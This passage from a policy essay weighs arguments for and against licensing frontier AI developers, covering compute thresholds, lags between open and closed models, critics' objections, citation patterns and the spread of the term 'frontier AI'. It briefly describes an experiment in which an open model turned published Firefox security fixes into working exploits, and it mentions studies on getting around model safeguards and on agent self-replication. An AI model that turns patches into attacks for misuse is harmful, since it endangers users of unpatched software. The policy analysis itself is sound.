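| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 147 |
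| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used just over a quarter of GPT-4's training compute and scored 22 points higher. It roughly matched the score of Grok 4, which may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and each score could be off by several points. Still, a license requirement starting at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or even at 10<sup>25</sup>, would not have covered Kimi K2.5.

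Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index. Mantell and Stewart note that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months, while the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for questions they have seen.

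A license that applied only to closed American models might therefore have gained months rather than the "few years" Narayanan and Kapoor thought possible. The gaps between closed and open models arose without licensing, so a law that also restricted publishing weights might have lengthened them. But many of the strongest open models come from China, and a US law could not stop Chinese companies from publishing them. Anderljung and colleagues suggested applying the rules to any model used in a country, wherever its developer is based. That would influence a foreign company that wanted American customers, but not a criminal who downloads a model.

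### Rules on models or rules on uses

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected to regulating model development at all. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that such a tool will never do harm. Howard argues that if the law requires that guarantee, a developer has to keep the model private and sell only a restricted service based on it. The company's staff, and anyone who steals the weights, will then have a far more powerful tool than everyone else.

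Howard thought this gap would be most dangerous if AI became as powerful as its makers hoped. People seeking power would then try to steal the models, get senior jobs at the companies that owned them, or control the licensing board, which could become one of the most powerful bodies in the world. If AI turned out to be less powerful, Howard expected the rules to be unnecessary and perhaps to favor some companies, but he thought society could tolerate that.

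Howard preferred to hold people liable for harmful uses and to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Governments could also secure the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA. That would take a lot of work, but less than policing every computer that could help train a model.

Howard's argument overstates what Anderljung and colleagues asked for. They wanted enough confidence that developers had reduced the severe risks, not proof that a model could never do harm. But Howard was right that their proposal would restrict access to the most dangerous models, because they wanted developers to keep the weights of such models private. For those models, the choice is between unequal access to a dangerous capability and making it available to everyone.

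Howard also wrote that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. This is harder to defend now that companies have lost control of unreleased models, as happened in 2026. Howard could answer that internal tests count as use, but then rules on use would apply inside the company before release, which is much of what a development license was meant to achieve.

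In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek, who helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, defended rules on development in the online magazine Lawfare. They agreed that regulating use can address many of the dangers and that many harmful uses are already illegal. But they wanted several layers of rules, as in aviation, where the government approves an aircraft's design and also decides who may fly it. For example, only vetted researchers might get access to a model that could identify new pathogens, because punishing someone after they had misused it might be too late.

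They also wanted software makers to get vulnerability-finding models first, so that they could fix their products before hackers had the same models. An experiment in October 2026 shows why the order matters. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

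Howard had expected wide access to help defenders, as it has with open-source software. Defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, and may find some flaws before attackers do. But better tools for finding flaws do not stop an attacker from reading a published fix and exploiting the flaw before the update reaches users. To prevent this, Firefox's makers would have to deliver fixes faster or publish them later.

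### The missing agency and tests

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) objected to licensing on practical grounds in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. A licensing system needs an agency, eligibility rules and tests that a model must pass, which would take months, if not years, to create. The government would also struggle to hire the staff, since fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the US took government jobs.

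*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) explains why testing models for a license would be difficult. A car crash test simulates common kinds of accident, but nobody knows all the uses of a new foundation model, so officials can't simulate the ways it might fail. The US can already license some AI products. By August 2024 the FDA had authorized 950 medical devices that use AI, but each had a medical purpose it could be tested against.

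Guha and colleagues also doubted that licensing would address the right danger. An attacker who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory and materials as well as information, so governments might reduce the risk more by regulating laboratories. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had got hints from chatbots in an hour, but Guha and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia offered similar ones. Later evidence is mixed. Newer models helped novices a great deal in the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, so the comparison with Wikipedia is out of date. But few people succeeded in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which supports controls on laboratories.

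One answer to the lack of tests is what Anderljung and Korinek call a "safety case". The company would have to argue, with evidence, that its model does not pose unacceptable risks, and officials would look for weaknesses in the argument. The agency could open without a complete set of tests, but it would still need staff who could recognize a bad argument.

Guha and colleagues preferred two other measures. Developers would report harmful behavior by their models to the government, which could refer each case to an existing regulator or find that none covered it. Outside auditors would check companies' claims under government supervision, as auditors of public companies do in the US. Both measures would help officials learn about the risks without first building a large agency.

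These measures have weaknesses too. Incident reports often arrive after the harm, and auditors need agreed standards as much as a licensing agency does. New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, but twice delayed enforcing it because so many people asked what the audits had to include. Guha and colleagues themselves describe this case, and warn that auditors who depend on a company for payment may approve whatever it does.

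Lawmakers have mostly chosen measures like these over licenses, though it is too early to judge the outside audits that companies promised in the White House accord.

### Lessons from radio licenses

Tom Wheeler's objection came from his experience as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, when he oversaw more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies. In *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, Wheeler (2024) argues that a license enriches its holder by excluding competitors, and that the holder can use the resulting power to weaken the license's conditions. For example, broadcasters once had duties to promote fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry persuaded the government to relax or drop many of them.

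Licensing did not stop unlicensed broadcasting either. The FCC shut down one station that consisted of a laptop and a radio transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected downloadable models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

Wheeler still wanted a new agency and binding standards, but for every AI provider rather than a few licensed companies. One model was the FCC's rule for devices that emit radio signals, which applied even to the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo. Requiring products to meet government criteria can be close to licensing, so Wheeler's main objection is to giving a few companies a privilege.

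AI licenses would not have to be such a privilege, because a government could license every developer that met its standards. Radio licenses are valuable partly because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. Large companies would still have an advantage, because they could more easily afford to comply. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If a license cost $50 million a year in tests, staff and audits, that would equal more than 11% of Anthropic's 2023 spending on computing and infrastructure, but only about 0.1% at the 2026 rate.

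Evidence from licensed occupations is mixed. Guha and colleagues cite research that links lobbying by doctors' groups to stricter licensing in health care, and studies in which licensing improved the quality of care. They also note that the number of organizations lobbying on AI in the US rose from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022. Such lobbying is a reason to examine a proposal carefully, but a rule that benefits Microsoft or OpenAI may also benefit the public.

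The leading companies have pulled ahead without a licensing law. Their spending on computing power keeps most competitors out, and a license could only have added to that advantage. Anyone who wants a less concentrated industry would therefore have to do more than oppose licensing.

### Can a license be unenforceable and still protect incumbents?

In their most extreme forms, the objections that licensing is unenforceable and that it protects the largest companies contradict each other. If everyone could ignore the law, a license would protect nobody, because unlicensed companies would compete freely. Licensed companies might be well protected if the government could stop all unlicensed development, but then the law would be enforceable.

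Both objections can be correct if the law restrains some people and not others. A start-up with investors, offices and paying customers cannot easily ignore a licensing law, but a criminal group or a foreign government can. The law would then remove honest competitors and leave the people it was meant to stop. In radio, for example, licensed stations kept most of the market while pirate stations stayed on the air.

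The effect of licensing on both danger and competition depends on which models need a license. A requirement that covers only the few most expensive models would exclude almost no start-ups, because they could not afford to build such a model anyway. It would reach the developers most likely to create a new danger, but miss cheaper models that later gain the same abilities, as Kimi K2.5 did. A lower threshold would cover more of those models but also burden more small developers, and criminals would still ignore it.

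A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as developers use more compute. Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. An agency could probably examine 30 models in detail, but 200 would be much harder. Raising the threshold would limit the agency's work, but it would exempt models that had needed a license a few years earlier, even if they were still dangerous.

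The reasonable version of the two objections is therefore that licensing can delay the most expensive new models but can't contain a capability once it becomes cheap, and that licensing damages competition more the longer a government tries to contain that capability.

A market with few developers has its own dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a flaw in one model could expose thousands of products built on it. If many employers used the same model to screen applicants, it might reject the same person everywhere. A handful of companies would also have great influence over which opinions chatbots express. But a regulator can supervise five developers more closely than 500. A government that licensed only a few companies would have to be confident in its supervision, because each company's mistakes would affect more people.

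### The complaint that the paper was too weak

Some people who feared a catastrophe thought *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, asked for too little. In July 2023 a reviewer on an online forum praised the paper by Shevlane and colleagues but called this one unambitious. The reviewer found its support for licensing half-hearted and complained that it did not specify when a developer should stop a training run. The reviewer also thought fines were inadequate for a company that repeatedly ignored its regulator, since a single violation might kill everyone.

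Markus Anderljung accepted much of this in a reply, favoring approval before release and ideally before especially risky training runs. Cloud companies might have to check that customers buying very large amounts of compute had a license. But Anderljung thought the paper's main value was that it got authors from many organizations to support regulation publicly, even if this weakened the recommendations. Another author replied that no system can prevent every violation, and that the paper had mentioned but not emphasized oversight of development.

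Howard and the reviewer read the same paper so differently partly because Howard was criticizing the system that licensing might grow into, while the reviewer was criticizing the cautious terms in which 24 authors had proposed it. The reviewer was right that the paper lacked a rule for stopping training. But a precise rule would have required a reliable way to identify a dangerous model partway through training, and nobody had one in 2023.

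### What the authors conceded

The section on uncertainties in *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts several of the critics' points. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that received licenses. Regulators who relied on those companies for expertise might come to favor them. Corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to decide who may build AI.

The paper suggested that officials who left the agency should have to wait before working for a company they had regulated, and that staff should rotate between roles. It also suggested that the agency consult independent experts and a wide range of interest groups, and that governments act against companies that abused their dominance and help people get access to safe, useful models. In their Lawfare article, Anderljung and Korinek suggested that subsidies for smaller developers could include access to public computing resources.

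These remedies address regulatory capture better than market concentration. A waiting period makes it harder for a company to reward a friendly official with a job. But for a start-up to compete at the frontier, a subsidy would have to cover far more than the cost of a license. The paper offers least on abuse by governments. It asks where the licensing power should sit and what checks it would need, but leaves those questions to later work.

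### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that a society that relies on keeping powerful models in few hands will be badly prepared if someone leaks or steals one. They recommend "resilience", or preparing to limit the damage. Governments would restrict dangerous materials, help defenders use AI, protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, and encourage competition, including through open models.

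Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing on principle. They think a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too poorly grounded to justify such restrictions. This standard puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened. But people at risk from a dangerous release also have a claim to protection, and reasonable people may reject the belief that a release is safe.

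Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help under either view of AI, and Anderljung and colleagues supported several of them. The two views conflict over open models and restrictions on who may build powerful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if superintelligent AI were coming, limiting the number of developers might be necessary, and that open models could make such a system harder to control. They reject that scenario and expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations adopt new technology slowly.

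Slow adoption by ordinary organizations does not protect against a criminal who needs only one model and one vulnerable target. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course. But a government could not recall an open model that proved dangerous, whereas it could repeal a licensing law that proved unnecessary, although the companies the law protected might resist.

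## How widely were the papers cited, and by whom?

A search found no reliable, dated citation count for any of the three core papers, or for technical, ethics or law papers from 2023 to compare them with, so there is no sound basis for ranking them by citations. *Frontier AI Regulation* drew lengthy replies from critics, which is one sign that people noticed it. A few later documents also show what people used the papers for.

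### Why citation counts differ

Jonas Schuett led the expert survey and helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. Rankless' profile page *Jonas Schuett*, built on the open database OpenAlex, lists 13 papers and gives two totals for their citations, 767 and 310. The smaller total includes only "indexed" citations, which Rankless defines as those from papers that have themselves been cited.

The profile gives the indexed citation count of each of the 13 papers but not its title. The highest count is 93, so if either core paper is on the list, it had at most 93 citations under this strict counting rule in 2026. Its total under a looser rule could be several times higher.

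Databases also differ in what they cover. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. They found that OpenAlex includes most preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. But it omits papers that companies publish only on their own websites, and it had none from Anthropic. An OpenAlex count therefore leaves out any citations of Shevlane and colleagues in those missing papers. Databases of scholarly articles may also miss citations in reports by governments and think tanks, which often put their references in footnotes. A count can also be too high if a database treats a preprint and its published version as two papers.

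To compare organizations, Strauss and colleagues divide each citation among a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half of each citation. Under this rule, 100 citations of "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" would give Google DeepMind about 48, OpenAI ten and Anthropic five, whereas a cruder count that didn't divide citations would give each company all 100.

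Even after dividing the credit, the team found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. For research on generative AI as a whole, the five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22. A high count for a core paper might therefore owe something to its authors' employers. (One member of the team, Tim O'Reilly, had co-written the 2023 proposal for a national registry.)

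### One government reference list

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, has 279 notes in its current version. One cites Shevlane and colleagues, but none cites Anderljung and colleagues, the expert survey or any of the other 2023 proposals for registries, licenses and international certification.

The government predicts in its paper that models will fail in new ways after release, in situations that earlier evaluations did not cover. A note there cites the section on limitations and hazards in "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks". Shevlane and colleagues wrote that paper mainly to argue for more testing, but officials used it here to explain what testing misses. A citation count would not distinguish this note from one that endorsed the paper's proposals.

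Experimental work appears more often. Four notes cite Kinniment and colleagues' study of whether AI agents could replicate themselves. One uses it as evidence that agents struggle with long tasks, because they were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news stories and failed to identify a company's recent hires. Two notes cite an article in which Bender and Hanna ask people to focus on AI's present harms instead of the end of humanity, and two cite a paper by Korinek and Vipra on market concentration. These numbers come from a single document about capabilities and risks, so they don't show which papers mattered most elsewhere. A document about regulation would probably have cited *Frontier AI Regulation* more often.

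The government's paper nevertheless covers all three problems that Anderljung and colleagues described, but cites other sources for them. On sudden new abilities, officials cited the research that reported them and the reply that called them a mirage. They also cited the Stanford project that imitated ChatGPT and studies on getting around a model's safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues had discussed much of the same research, so officials could have taken the ideas from *Frontier AI Regulation* without citing it, or found them in the same sources.

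The drafters had contact with this group of researchers. Their notes list five other works by Anton Korinek, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and cite the study of cheap improvements by Davidson and colleagues as "forthcoming", about two months before it came out. Three of the eight experts who reviewed the discussion paper had co-written a core paper. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano worked on the evaluations paper, and Sara Hooker worked on *Frontier AI Regulation*. Arvind Narayanan, who had argued against licensing, was also a reviewer. According to the government, the reviewers only gave comments, and the discussion paper does not represent their views.

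A second government document from that month, the UK's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), is closer in content to the core papers' proposals. It lists nine practices for developers, including testing models throughout their life, setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause development if a model reaches a threshold before the agreed safeguards are in place. But the UK government traced six of the nine to commitments that leading companies had made in July 2023, and credited the rest of the document's material broadly to companies, academics and civil society. It described the list as a menu for developers, not as policy that anyone had to enact.

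### What people used the papers for

The Unjournal, a project that commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to examine Schuett and colleagues' survey. david_reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025) reported in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* that both evaluators rated the survey highly and found it useful for policy, but criticized its sampling, classification of practices and interpretation of the results.

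Those criticisms matter because other people may repeat the headline without the details. *New Survey*, the summary Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues wrote for GovAI's blog, reported "overwhelming support" among "leading experts". Someone who cites only that summary might not realize how the team chose those experts.

Six documents that cite or respond to a core paper use it in quite different ways:

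| Later document | Core paper | Use | Authors in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Expert survey | Evidence of support for safety standards | Anderljung and Schuett |
| Howard, 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Target, as too restrictive | None |
| Forum review, July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Target, as too weak | None |
| UK government, October 2023 | "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" | Evidence of the limits of testing | No named authors, but Bengio and Christiano reviewed it |
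| Anderljung and Korinek, January 2024 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Proposal to adopt | Both |
| david_reinstein and Pacchiardi, 2025 | Expert survey | Assessment of its quality | None |

In these six documents, the only people who used a core paper to support a proposal had helped write that paper. Everyone else criticized a paper, assessed it or borrowed a warning from it. The sample is too small to show whether this is typical, and it isn't random. Many other people may have cited the papers with approval. But a large number of citations would not show that the papers had many supporters, since Howard's attack and the authors' own defense would each count as one.

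### How "frontier AI" became an official term

Anderljung and colleagues introduced their subject as "what we term 'frontier AI' models" in their abstract, dated July 6, 2023. Shevlane and colleagues had already written about frontier models in May. The July paper added a definition based on how dangerous such models could be.

Within four months, the term "frontier AI" was common in the British government. By October 30, the country's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had published the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (DSIT, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). At the November summit, participating governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outsiders evaluate "frontier AI models", according to a statement published by the UK government.

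British officials left danger out of their definition of frontier AI. They defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as good as the best existing ones. GO-Science, the government's science office, called this "the government's chosen definition". The discussion paper's note for the definition cites the government's own introduction to the summit, so readers can't tell from the reference list where officials got the term.

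The British definition is closer to how Shevlane and colleagues used "frontier" in May than to Anderljung and colleagues' July definition. Under it, a dangerous model would stop being "frontier" once its rivals had moved far enough ahead. Officials dealt with danger separately, at least in part. The summit's scope also included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as some models for bioengineering, which the July definition excluded.

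The meaning of "dangerous capabilities" also broadened. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* uses the term for any ability to cause "significant harm" through deliberate misuse or accident, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had reserved it for capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. An ability to run profitable email scams might therefore count as dangerous only under the broader definition.

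GovAI, the researchers' own organization, later used wording much like the government's. The abstract of *From Principles to Rules*, on GovAI's page about Markus Anderljung, describes frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced. American lawmakers have since added definitions based on computing power and on hacking ability.

| Who used the term | Date | What makes a model "frontier" |
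|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues | May 2023 | Close to or beyond the best existing models, and different from them in scale, design or behavior |
| Anderljung and colleagues | July 2023 | Highly capable, and possibly dangerous enough to threaten public safety |
| UK government | October 2023 | General-purpose, and at least as capable as the most advanced models |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | Trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
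| US executive order | June 2026 | Reaches a classified level of cyber capability |

GPT-4 was one of the British government's examples of frontier AI in 2023. Its training took an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a fifth of California's threshold. Two governments can therefore both say they regulate or test frontier AI and mean different models. The July definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, so it isn't surprising that the word "frontier" spread more widely than its original meaning.

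### A small research community

*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) analyzed publication data and found that AI safety research had grown significantly since 2015, but with a "severe lack" of work on concrete policies. A fairly small group of people wrote the 2023 papers, which helped to fill that gap.

A larger study suggests that AI safety researchers in general tend to work with each other. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences. They classed papers on subjects such as robustness, deceptive models and catastrophic risk as safety, and papers on fairness, accountability and present harms as ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among authors with at least two papers.

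They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Shuffling the labels at random produced much less separation, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Only 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two camps. If the few people who wrote those papers stopped working with the other camp, the two camps would have much less contact.

The division is less complete than the 83.1% may suggest. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the authors in their network as "mixed", because their papers contained keywords from both fields. They also left out preprints, so the core papers were probably not in their data. And they studied co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered a noisy sign of influence. Their result makes it plausible that safety researchers also mostly cite each other, but they didn't measure this.

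### Influence without footnotes

Several of the papers' authors dealt with governments directly. Markus Anderljung had been a senior policy specialist at the UK Cabinet Office, according to the OECD's page on him. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he described leading a GovAI team that advised governments and AI developers, sometimes by suggesting changes to a specific plan.

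Jess Whittlestone, who worked on both central papers, helped write up a workshop held seven weeks before the summit. Hicks, Guest and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* that the workshop was meant to inform the British government's thinking about how to find risks in foundation models. Jade Leung, who also worked on both papers, left OpenAI for government. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, reported in 2024 that Leung had joined in October 2023 and had become its chief technology officer. Leung could then put ideas about evaluation into practice without citing any paper.

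These careers make it likely that the authors influenced how the British government tests models, but they don't show which ideas came from the papers, because officials also heard from companies, critics and other researchers. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned in July. The White House may have taken the number from their paper, or both may have got it from the same advisers. Laws and executive orders rarely cite research, so settling the question would take early drafts of the order or interviews with the people who chose the number.
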